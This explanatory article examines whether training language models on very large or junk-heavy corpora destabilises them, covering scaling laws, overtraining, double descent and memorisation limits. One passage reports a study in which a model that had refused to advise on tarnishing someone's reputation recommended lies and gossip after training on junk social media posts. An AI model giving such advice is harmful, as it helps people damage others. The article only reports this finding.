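# Information overload in AI: does training on too much data destabilise a model?

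## What would it mean for an AI model to be given too much data?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers make one by training it on a body of text (a corpus), which now comes to trillions of words for a single model. Data overload is the popular idea that so much text, or so much bad text, must eventually damage the model by filling it up, confusing it or making it unstable. The idea comes from a common view of the human mind, which tires and loses focus when it takes in too much at once.

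The idea has reached the press through two phrases, "catastrophic overtraining" and "brain rot". The first comes from a study by researchers at four American universities, who found that a small model trained for longer could do worse once they had adjusted it for a task. In TechRadar's *'Catastrophic overtraining' could harm large language AI models*, Wayne Williams warned of "internal instability" and concluded that sometimes "less really is more". On "brain rot", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in Fortune's *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text* that viral social media posts do to models what they seem to do to people. Gizmodo described models consuming "a near-endless stream of absolute trash" from the web. *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), published by Texas A&M, where some of the "brain rot" researchers work, describes humans and models encountering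 the same clickbait online.

A model's developers collect the text, filter it and decide what goes in. The overtraining researchers varied how much text a model got, while the brain-rot researchers varied how much of it was junk. The brain-rot result is therefore about the kind of text, and would matter just as much for a small corpus. Neither group found a model that had run out of capacity. Following the text through a training run helps show why, and what "too much" could mean instead.

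### What happens to the text

K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, published the settings, data and logs for a family of six open models built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The 7B model is a convenient example. It has about 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model (the "7" leaves out the tables that translate text into numbers and back). These parameters hold nothing useful at the start, so all of the model's abilities have to come from changing them.

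Before training, software splits the text into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or sometimes a single punctuation mark. Developers measure the amount of training text in tokens. The 7B model has a fixed vocabulary of 250,624 different tokens.

Training then goes in steps. At each step the program fetches one batch, which for this model means 2,432 passages of 8,192 tokens each, or 19.9 million tokens. At every position in every passage the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, using only the tokens that come earlier in the passage. The program compares this forecast with the token that really comes next and works out the loss, the model's average error:

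loss = −(1/n) × Σ log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

Here n is the number of predictions in the batch. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if that probability were always one.

Next comes the only part of the process that leaves a mark on the model. For each parameter the program calculates a slope, that is, how quickly the loss would rise if that one number went up a little. It then moves the parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

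new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step. For the 7B model, it rises over the first 3,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and stays there until the end of the run. The K2 Team used AdamW, a refinement of this rule that bases each step on running averages of recent slopes and also shrinks every parameter very slightly. The program then repeats the process with a new batch, for 1.1 million steps and 21.9 trillion tokens in all.

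Nothing in this loop can back up. A person facing a flood of messages has to cope with them at the speed at which they arrive, whereas a training program fetches the next batch only when it has finished with the last. The text still to come sits on a disk, where it puts no strain on the model. Nor does the model swell as it goes. It has the same 9 billion parameters after the last step as before the first, and they fit in a file of 18 gigabytes, while the training data that the K2 Team released for the family takes up 21.6 terabytes, about 1,200 times as much. The model plainly isn't keeping a copy of all that. (How much it *can* keep is a fair question, but a question about capacity, and a full store is not the same thing as a broken one.)

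If anything, the effect of early data tends to fade during training rather than accumulate. At each step, AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly, multiplying it by 1 − 0.000018 on the 7B model's settings. This compounds, so after about 55,600 steps (1.1 trillion tokens, or a twentieth of the run), only about 37% remains of whatever an early batch added to a parameter, unless later text has pushed the parameter the same way again. Later text therefore keeps reinforcing patterns that recur, but does much less to preserve a one-off.

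Training on more text can keep changing a model's parameters. Each batch adjusts the same parameters that earlier batches adjusted, and the change may not be an improvement. It might undo something useful, make the model more vulnerable to the next disturbance, or teach it an unwanted habit. If "overload" means anything for a language model, it has to mean harm of this kind.

The loop above describes pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus. Developers follow it with fine-tuning, a later round on a smaller, chosen dataset, to change what the model does, for example so that it answers questions instead of continuing a document. Between the two stages, the K2 Team trained the 7B model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully picked text. They then fine-tuned it on 250 billion tokens of demonstrations, a little over 1% of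 the pre-training total. The distinction between stages matters for reading the press claims, because harm that shows up after fine-tuning may come from pre-training, from fine-tuning, or from how the two fit together.

### How much text models now get

The K2 Team's total of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (written by other models), is not unusual by current standards. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 19.9 trillion for the main phase of pre-training and another 9.3 trillion for the phase in which the learning rate falls. Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1 and chose to leave synthetic text out of pre-training. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reports 32 trillion for the smaller of its two new models and 33 trillion for the larger. According to the online table *synthetic pretraining tracker*, two models from 2025 used even more, with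 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* and Willison's *Inkling* (2026). That count includes images, audio and video as well as text, so it isn't quite comparable with the others. Willison also found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation of its data. Outsiders can check the K2 Team's number because the team released its data, but they have to take most of the other figures on trust.

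The largest figure in circulation is also the least certain. MiniMax, announcing its model M3, wrote that it was now able to scale its training data "to the order of 100 trillion tokens", again with images and other material mixed in. MiniMax was describing how much data its pipeline can supply, and did not say that M3 was trained on that much. NVIDIA, whose chips run the model, describes M3 as having trained across roughly 100 trillion tokens, but MiniMax's product page gives no token count. It's safer to treat 100 trillion as a goal that MiniMax may or may not have reached.

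These totals make the comparison with a human mind look rather strained. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how models store common phrases, estimates that an average person has met about 350 million words of language by college age. The K2 Team's corpus is roughly 60,000 times larger, though tokens and words aren't the same unit. The study cautions against reading much into such ratios, because people encounter language alongside a great deal of other information, while a model gets only the text. Still, if models became overloaded at anything like the amount of language a person meets, none of those listed above would have worked.

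A raw total is also hard to interpret without the size of the model trained on it. Alibaba trained every model in the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, which received 60,000 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its 33 trillion tokens come to about 21 per parameter, or nearly 700 if one counts only the 49 billion parameters that the model uses for any given token. The two corpora are nearly the same size, but the ratios differ by a factor of about a hundred or of thousands, depending on which parameters one counts. All of these developers ended up with a model that works, which rules out a fixed ceiling somewhere below 30 or 40 trillion tokens, but some of the models might still have been better with less data.

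### A limit that has nothing to do with training

A language model does fill up in one place, its context window, which is the amount of text that a finished model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any pasted documents and the conversation so far. DeepSeek-V4 and Inkling both have windows of a million tokens, which is much longer than a novel but tiny compared with a training corpus. The model stores intermediate results for every token in the window, and in the standard design the total amount of computing grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek-AI put much of its effort into reducing these demands, and at a million tokens its larger model needs 27% of the computing per token and 10% of the stored intermediate data that its predecessor did. A model may still use the text poorly even when it fits, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026)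 lists worse performance in long conversations among the model's known limitations. But the parameters don't change during a conversation, and a new conversation starts with an empty window. A chatbot that becomes confused after three hours of conversation has therefore run into a limit on use, and there may be nothing wrong with its training data.

### Stability, generalisation and behaviour

When applied to training, which does change the parameters, "the data damaged the model" can mean that the training run failed, that the finished model does worse on new material, or that it acts differently from before. People confuse these meanings without noticing, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

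Stability concerns whether the training run itself fails. The loss should fall gradually over hundreds of thousands of steps, but sometimes it jumps (a loss spike). It may then settle again, or the run may be lost. The K2 Team met such spikes while training its largest model and responded by returning to an earlier saved copy. It saved a copy about every 250 steps to make this easy, and used a monitor to track the loss so that a run that went wrong could be restarted or rewound. Engineers see these problems during training, and a run that breaks down completely leaves no usable model.

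Generalisation is how well the model copes with text it has never seen. A model can lower its training loss just by becoming good at the particular passages it was given, so developers also measure the loss on text held back from training and run tests such as exam questions and programming tasks. Training loss can improve while the loss on held-back text gets worse. When K2 Team researchers halved the batch size on three small models, the one whose training loss improved most, by 5.1%, was 0.1% worse on held-back text. Keeping the test text unseen takes care when the training corpus covers much of the public web. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic tested on recent, little-cited research papers and excluded any document that shared a stretch of 96 characters with the training data.

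Behaviour is what the model does with what it has learned, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, what tone it takes, and whether it works through a problem before answering. Behaviour can change a lot without indicating much about how well the model predicts text. When the brain-rot researchers asked one model for the best way to tarnish somebody's reputation, it declined. After training on nothing but junk posts, it recommended lies and gossip, according to Texas A&M. The model presumably knew about gossip before that training. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and used a brief extra round of training to address this.

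The "internal instability" in TechRadar refers to a drop in scores after fine-tuning. Both versions of the model in that study completed pre-training, so neither was unstable in the engineer's sense. The brain-rot coverage combines a loss of reasoning ability, which falls under generalisation, with a change in personality and manners, which falls under behaviour. Neither the extra text nor the junk text stopped a model from training.

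## Does a model get worse when it is trained on more text?

A language model usually doesn't get worse when it is trained on more text, as long as the text is new to it. At the model sizes and amounts of text that researchers have tested, the model's loss on unseen text keeps falling as the training text grows, though each additional batch of text lowers it by less. There are exceptions in simple statistical models and on some unusual tasks, but the pattern is regular enough to describe with a formula.

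### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They then looked for a formula that would give a model's final loss from its size and its amount of text. People call the result the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it:

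L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is". A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results.

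The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and found that the printed formula didn't fit them. One cause was rounding. The other was that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula is:

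L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size term is 0.1733, however much text it is trained on. After 160 billion tokens, the data term is 0.1662, so the predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.1733 + 0.1662 = 2.1567. After 15 trillion tokens, the data term falls to 0.0316 and the predicted loss to 2.0221. Training on about 94 times as much text therefore lowers the predicted loss by 0.135, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token from 11.6% to 13.2%.

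Each doubling of the text removes about 22% of the remaining data term, so the predicted loss always falls, but by less each time. Going from 160 to 320 billion tokens lowers it by 0.037, whereas going from 15 to 30 trillion lowers it by only 0.007. Beyond 15 trillion tokens, even an endless supply of new text would lower it by no more than 0.032.

That last point is weaker evidence than it looks, because with B and β both positive, the data term can only shrink as D grows. The formula therefore couldn't describe a model that got worse with more text. The stronger evidence is that most of the original runs follow the curve. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit had unusually high losses, but those models were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which is too little text for their size.

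Fifteen trillion tokens is also 30 times the largest amount used in the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits the original runs well but becomes less accurate as it is extrapolated to runs with more computing power. The formula's constants are also uncertain. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, about the size of the entire data term at 15 trillion tokens. I would trust the direction and rough size of the predicted improvement, but not its value to three decimal places.

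Direct measurements also show models improving with more text. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) trained a standard model with 238 million parameters on 12.5 billion tokens and again on 100 billion. Its perplexity on held-back text (another way of expressing the loss, where lower is also better) fell from 14.65 to 12.15. That is a drop of 0.19 in the loss. The corrected formula gives 0.22, which is fairly close given that the text and vocabulary were different.

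### What the 20-token rule means

The law is also the source of a rule of thumb that developers should use about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule is a guide to how large a model should be, given a fixed amount of computing power for training, and not a limit on how much text the model can safely be trained on.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a model four times larger on only a quarter as much text. The corrected formula shows the effect of choosing a model that is too large or too small for the available compute.

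| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 20 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 2.374 |
| 2 billion | 640 billion | 320 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 2.198 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 2.157 |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 1.25 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 2.200 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.022 |

The models in the three middle rows cost the same to train, and the 8-billion-parameter model is the best of them. But the 2-billion-parameter model is much better at 320 tokens per parameter than at 20 (first row), so the extra text did not make it worse. Its developer could have got a better model for the same money by training a larger one.

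Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether a large model does better with fewer parameters and more training text. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Earlier advice had favoured making models larger over training them on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this partly to a flaw in the 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, which used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule, before the learning rate has come down, performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs on less text looked less effective than they were.

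The number 20 isn't a constant of nature either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with the computing budget C:

D/N = K × C^((α − β)/(α + β))

where K is a constant. If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio is the same at every budget. With the corrected values the exponent is about −0.025, so a hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the best ratio by only about 11%. The original, faulty constants gave about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made a separate fit to results on another web corpus, C4, and its constants also work out at about 20. For diffusion language models, however, which produce text by a different method, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the best balance uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data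 than the Chinchilla recipe.

### Why developers go far past it

The 20-token rule leaves out the cost of running a model after training. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers choose to overtrain, which means pre-training a model on many more tokens than the number that gives the lowest loss for the computing power spent. The term describes how a developer divides a computing budget and doesn't imply that the training was excessive.

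The formula gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. The 8-billion-parameter model's predicted loss at 15 trillion tokens could be matched with the least training computation by a model of about 34 billion parameters trained on about 645 billion tokens. Training that larger model would take less than a fifth of the computation. But using a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the larger model would need more than four times as much computation to run. After about 11 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have needed less computation in total, which makes its extra training worthwhile if the model is popular.

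The last row of the table is a real model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Zeitoun and colleagues put its training data at 15 trillion tokens, 94 times the amount given by the rule. They put OLMo 3 7B's at 6 trillion, about 43 times the amount given by the rule.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) first tested this practice thoroughly in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three web datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter and no repeated text. For each ratio of tokens to parameters, they plotted the part of the loss above E against training computation on logarithmic axes. The lines were parallel, which means that more overtrained models were less efficient by a constant factor but improved at the same rate with more computation.

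Gadre and colleagues then used experiments on small models to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times more computation than those experiments. If heavy overtraining had begun to damage the model, the measured loss should have been well above the prediction, but it was not. This result covers ratios up to 640 tokens per parameter, far below the 60,000 of Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, so it can't be assumed to hold there.

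More recent work puts the cost of use into the calculation from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered a model that gets several independent attempts at each question and succeeds if any of them is right. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers correctly only 5% of the time has a 75% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 27 attempts. A small model costs less per attempt, so it can make more attempts on the same budget.

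Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 saved models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, including 21 that they had overtrained for the purpose. With the training and answering budgets fixed, the best overtrained model beat the best model chosen by the Chinchilla method on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, against 27.3% for one with 455 million. Under these budgets, the small model would get about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and about 27 attempts, while the large one would get about 21 tokens per parameter and two attempts.

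The tiny model won because it had more tries and got credit for one right answer among many wrong ones, which doesn't show that it was the better model. One right answer among many wrong ones is useful if something can pick it out, such as a program that checks code, and much less useful otherwise. Some of the scores were also very low (0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions), and all the models were small. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, but the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower, consistent with separate evidence that long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune.

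An appendix to the same paper overstates how far developers have exceeded the recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. It lists Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B at about 290, 857 and 889 times that ratio, but those figures are the numbers of tokens per parameter. For Llama 2 7B, for example, 2 trillion tokens divided by 7 billion parameters is 286. The correct multiples are about 14, 43 and 44.

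### When more data does hurt

In one well-understood case, adding good data makes a model worse, even if the model isn't a neural network. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed this with least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from d = 100 features by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The actual prices also contain random noise. Each of the n houses in the training data gives one equation in the 100 unknown weights.

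With 50 houses, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the usual training method, starting from zero, finds the set with the smallest weights. With 1,000 houses, no set fits exactly, so the method finds an approximate fit and the noise averages out. The problem arises at about 100 houses, where exactly one set of weights fits every price, including the noise, and that set usually contains some enormous weights.

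This happens because the hundredth house is nearly a mixture of the first 99. Only a small part of it is new, and the method has to use that part to fit all the remaining error in the price. Dividing ordinary noise by a very small number gives a very large weight, which makes the predictions for other houses inaccurate.

Nakkiran gives approximate formulas for the excess error, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable noise. Write σ² for the variance of the noise, and suppose that the squares of the true weights add up to 1. Then:

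for n < d: excess error ≈ (1 − n/d) + σ² × n/(d − n)

for n > d: excess error ≈ σ² × d/(n − d)

The σ² term is the variance caused by noise. It equals σ² at 50 examples and 9σ² at 90, goes to infinity at 100, then falls to 10σ² at 110 and 0.11σ² at 1,000. The next table uses σ² = 0.25.

| Examples (n) | Variance from noise | Excess error, plain least squares | Excess error, tuned regularisation |
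|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Setting every weight to zero would give an excess error of 1, so at 90 examples plain least squares does worse than a method that ignores the data. With this much noise, the error is lowest at 50 examples, rises until 100, and doesn't fall below its earlier low until about 133. Researchers call this pattern sample-wise double descent, because the error falls twice as the sample grows. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) later derived the spread of the error as well as its average, and confirmed under certain assumptions that the rise is more than a chance fluctuation. Nakkiran also cites experiments from 2019, by himself and others, in which more data made deep neural networks perform worse.

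The last column of the table shows the cure. Regularisation means adding a penalty for large weights, so that the method minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It no longer pays to use an enormous weight to match a bit of noise. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, showed that the best λ in this setting is dσ² divided by the sum of the squared true weights, which here is 25. (The figures in the last column come from their formula for the error, with a standard approximation for large random matrices.) They proved that with this λ, or any larger one, an extra example never raises the expected error.

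The proof assumes that the features are independent and on the same scale, the relationship is truly linear, and the noise has constant size. Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a more unusual dataset on which more examples could still make the model worse, even with the best λ. But tuned regularisation also removed the problem in their experiments with image-recognition networks. The peak seems to be largely a fault in the fitting method, which developers can correct without throwing away data.

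### Could a language model meet this peak?

It's hard to see how more text would make a model worse in ordinary pre-training. The peak depends on a method that keeps fitting the same examples until it matches them all exactly, including the noise. One-pass training uses each batch for a single small step, so a language model never gets the chance to fit the whole corpus.

One-pass training would also make the problem visible. At the peak in regression, the error is zero on the training data but huge on new data. In pre-training, however, the loss on each batch is calculated before the model learns from it, so with fresh text the training loss measures performance on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss. If a model were getting worse at new text, its training loss would rise.

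Parameters in a language model aren't the same thing as features in a regression, so any comparison of where the peak would be is crude. Still, if it were at about one token per parameter, the K2 Team's 7B model, which has 9 billion parameters, would have passed it after roughly 450 of its 1.1 million steps, and more text would take it further from the peak. Training also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which works against large weights much as the penalty does in regression.

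None of this is a proof, and it applies only to text the model hasn't already trained on. Repeating a small dataset many times, or fine-tuning on one until the model fits every example, looks much more like the regression problem.

### Tasks that get worse along the way

The loss is an average over a great deal of text, so it can fall even when a model gets worse in some areas. Gadre and colleagues could predict the average error over 17 tests from the loss, but noted that individual tests were harder to predict. Results on some tests do get worse as the loss falls.

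Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for such cases in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. They tested eight models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. They chose 12 multiple-choice tasks on which other researchers had found that larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. On five of the 12, accuracy also fell as training went on, and it fell faster in the larger models. The largest model showed signs of decline on three more.

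One of the five tasks, Memo Trap, asks the model to complete a famous quotation with a changed ending. The prompt might ask for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then give the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct continuation is "heavy", but a model that has learned the proverb will favour "fonder". Another task, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model gives more probability to a true statement or to a popular misconception, such as the idea that people should take antibiotics for a viral infection. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to break a repeating sequence of symbols when told to.

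In each of these examples, the wrong answer is the likely continuation in ordinary text, so a model that gets better at predicting text would plausibly give it more often. The model can still handle language, but it has learned a proverb or a common mistake well enough for that to override the instruction. This explanation is incomplete, though. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the competition that produced ten of the tasks, sorted them by the kind of trap, and Michaelov and Bergen found that these categories didn't cleanly separate the tasks on which performance got worse from those on which it didn't.

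A decline is also not always predictable. On Resisting Correction, where the model must copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes, accuracy generally rose with more training across the Pythia family, but the 12-billion-parameter model got worse after being among the best. McKenzie and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in a family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens of text. On three tasks where Pythia had shown no clear trend, the two largest Anthropic models began to decline.

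These results are a counterexample to the idea that more text improves everything, but we can't infer from them how common such declines are, because Michaelov and Bergen picked tasks where declines were already suspected. The models are also old. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, about a seventieth as many as the K2 Team's 7B model, and was not fine-tuned to follow instructions, the skill that Memo Trap and Resisting Correction require. To find out whether a current model has the same weakness, a developer would have to run the tasks again on saved copies of that model, including those from after fine-tuning.

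## Can a model run out of room for what it reads?

A model can run out of room, and by the usual measure a modern one does so very early in training. Its parameters can hold a limited amount of detail about particular passages, and researchers have measured that limit fairly directly. A model that has reached the limit can still get better at predicting text, but it loses detail, especially facts that appear rarely in the training data.

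### Measuring storage in bits per parameter

The unit of measurement is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose somebody picks a birth date at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. There are 67,200 possibilities, so it takes about 16 yes-or-no questions to find the right one, and the date contains about 16 bits. To see how much of this a model has stored, a researcher checks what probability it gives to the correct date:

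bits stored = log₂(number of possible answers) + log₂(probability given to the correct answer)

A model that gives the correct date a probability of 1/67,200 does no better than chance, so it has stored nothing about the date. If it gives the date a probability of one half, it has stored 15 of the 16 bits. Adding up the bits stored for every fact and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's storage in bits per parameter.

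This calculation requires knowing how many answers were possible, which nobody knows for ordinary text, so the two main estimates both use made-up data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented between 10,000 and 10 million people. Each person's randomly chosen details, such as birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, contained 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They used a program to turn these details into short biographies with varied wording, then trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on them.

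When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A model with about 30 million parameters could learn the facts about a million of these people almost perfectly. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another, so a model can beat chance only by memorising. The models memorised small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, the equivalent of roughly 36,000 strings for a model with 6.9 million parameters.

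The two numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts about each person, although their models also had to learn English sentences and connect each name with the right details. They also checked that, after fine-tuning, the models could answer questions using most of what they had learned. The random strings contained no language to learn, so everything the model stored counted. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. In a million steps of 2,048 strings each, a model is trained on each string in a set of 36,000 about 57,000 times.

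Neither number holds for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data method of Morris and colleagues on a different family of small models and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter. Storage still rose in proportion to model size, as in the earlier experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the working range for language models.

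### An 8-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens

Llama 3 8B can store 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 2 gigabytes of facts at 2 bits per parameter. The model's file takes up 16 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits, so most of the file's bits are not available for memorising. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision to 32 bits raised storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

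The training text is harder to measure, because much of it is predictable and takes little space to store. The loss gives a reasonable estimate, since a program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and the better the predictions, the smaller the result. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.022 for this model, which is 2.92 bits per token. Fifteen trillion tokens would therefore compress to about 5.5 terabytes. (Morris and colleagues put the corpus at about 7 terabytes.)

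That is about 1,500 times what the model can store at 3.6 bits per parameter. If it divided its storage equally across the corpus, it would have one bit for every 520 tokens. A novel of 130,000 tokens would get 250 bits, enough to store about fifteen random birth dates.

On these figures, about 10 billion tokens would fill the model's storage, less than a thousandth of its training text. The estimate is rough because Morris and colleagues measured storage in models 400 times smaller, but even with a tenfold error, the training text would be far too large to store. If a model broke down when the text exceeded its storage, Llama 3 8B would have done so near the start of training.

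### What happens past the limit

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text. They needed to separate memory of a passage (memorisation) from a general grasp of language (generalisation), since a model may complete "the capital of France is" correctly without having seen that exact sentence.

They did this by comparing each model with a reference model trained on much more text. Suppose a passage compresses to 200 bits using the reference model's predictions and to 150 bits using the tested model's. General knowledge of language shouldn't account for the difference, because the reference model has at least as much of it. The 50 bits saved therefore count as the tested model's memory of that passage.

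As the training set grew, the models remembered less of each passage. Morris and colleagues gave them the first 32 tokens of 64-token training passages. Models trained on very small sets could complete every passage. With large training sets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from passages that were easy to predict.

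It also became harder to tell which passages a model had trained on. The usual test is whether the model's loss on a passage is unusually low. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, this test scored 0.96 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a small training set. When the training set was nine times larger, the score was 0.55.

Meanwhile, the models got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them. For example, if a thousand passages mention that Paris is in France, learning this once and using it everywhere saves space. As in the double descent already familiar from regression, error rose temporarily when the text just about filled the model, then fell quickly as the training set grew further.

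These results are for an average passage in a dataset from which the researchers had carefully removed duplicates. A model may still memorise a passage word for word if it appears many times in the training text.

### Which facts get left out

Sharing information works well for grammar and for facts that many passages repeat, but not for a stranger's birth date, which can't be worked out from anything else. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when facts like this compete with ordinary text for a model's limited storage.

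Researchers mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with educational web pages and trained models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. For a model with 70 million parameters, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero as their share of the mixture rose from 10% to 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With biographies of 1.28 million people, the accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters was still near zero when the biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but jumped to 80% when they made up 40%.

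Longer training hardly helped. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long with the biographies at 20% of the mixture, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. Yet the model should have had enough room for them. Its 70 million parameters can store about 140 million bits at 2 bits each, and all 320,000 biographies came to less than 20 million bits if they contained about as much information as those of Allen-Zhu and Li.

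Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. Training reduces the average loss, so the best use of each bit of storage is whatever reduces that average most. Storing one more bit of a fact helps only when the fact comes up, so its value is proportional to f, the fact's frequency in the training text. The same bit could instead go towards predicting web text. If the loss on web text follows C + A/M^α, where M is the model's storage and the other letters are constants, the value of that bit is the slope of the curve. When the facts are a small part of the mixture, a fact is worth storing only if

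f > α × A / M^(α + 1)

The change is abrupt because every biography in the experiment appears equally often, so they all cross the threshold at about the same point. In real text, some facts are much more common than others, so a model would lose the rarest ones first.

The formula also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others, and found that the threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152 (the theory predicted 1.283). At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

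Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using questions based on Wikidata, a database of facts. Larger models in each family could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects. This evidence is less direct, because they couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training text and used Wikipedia page views instead.

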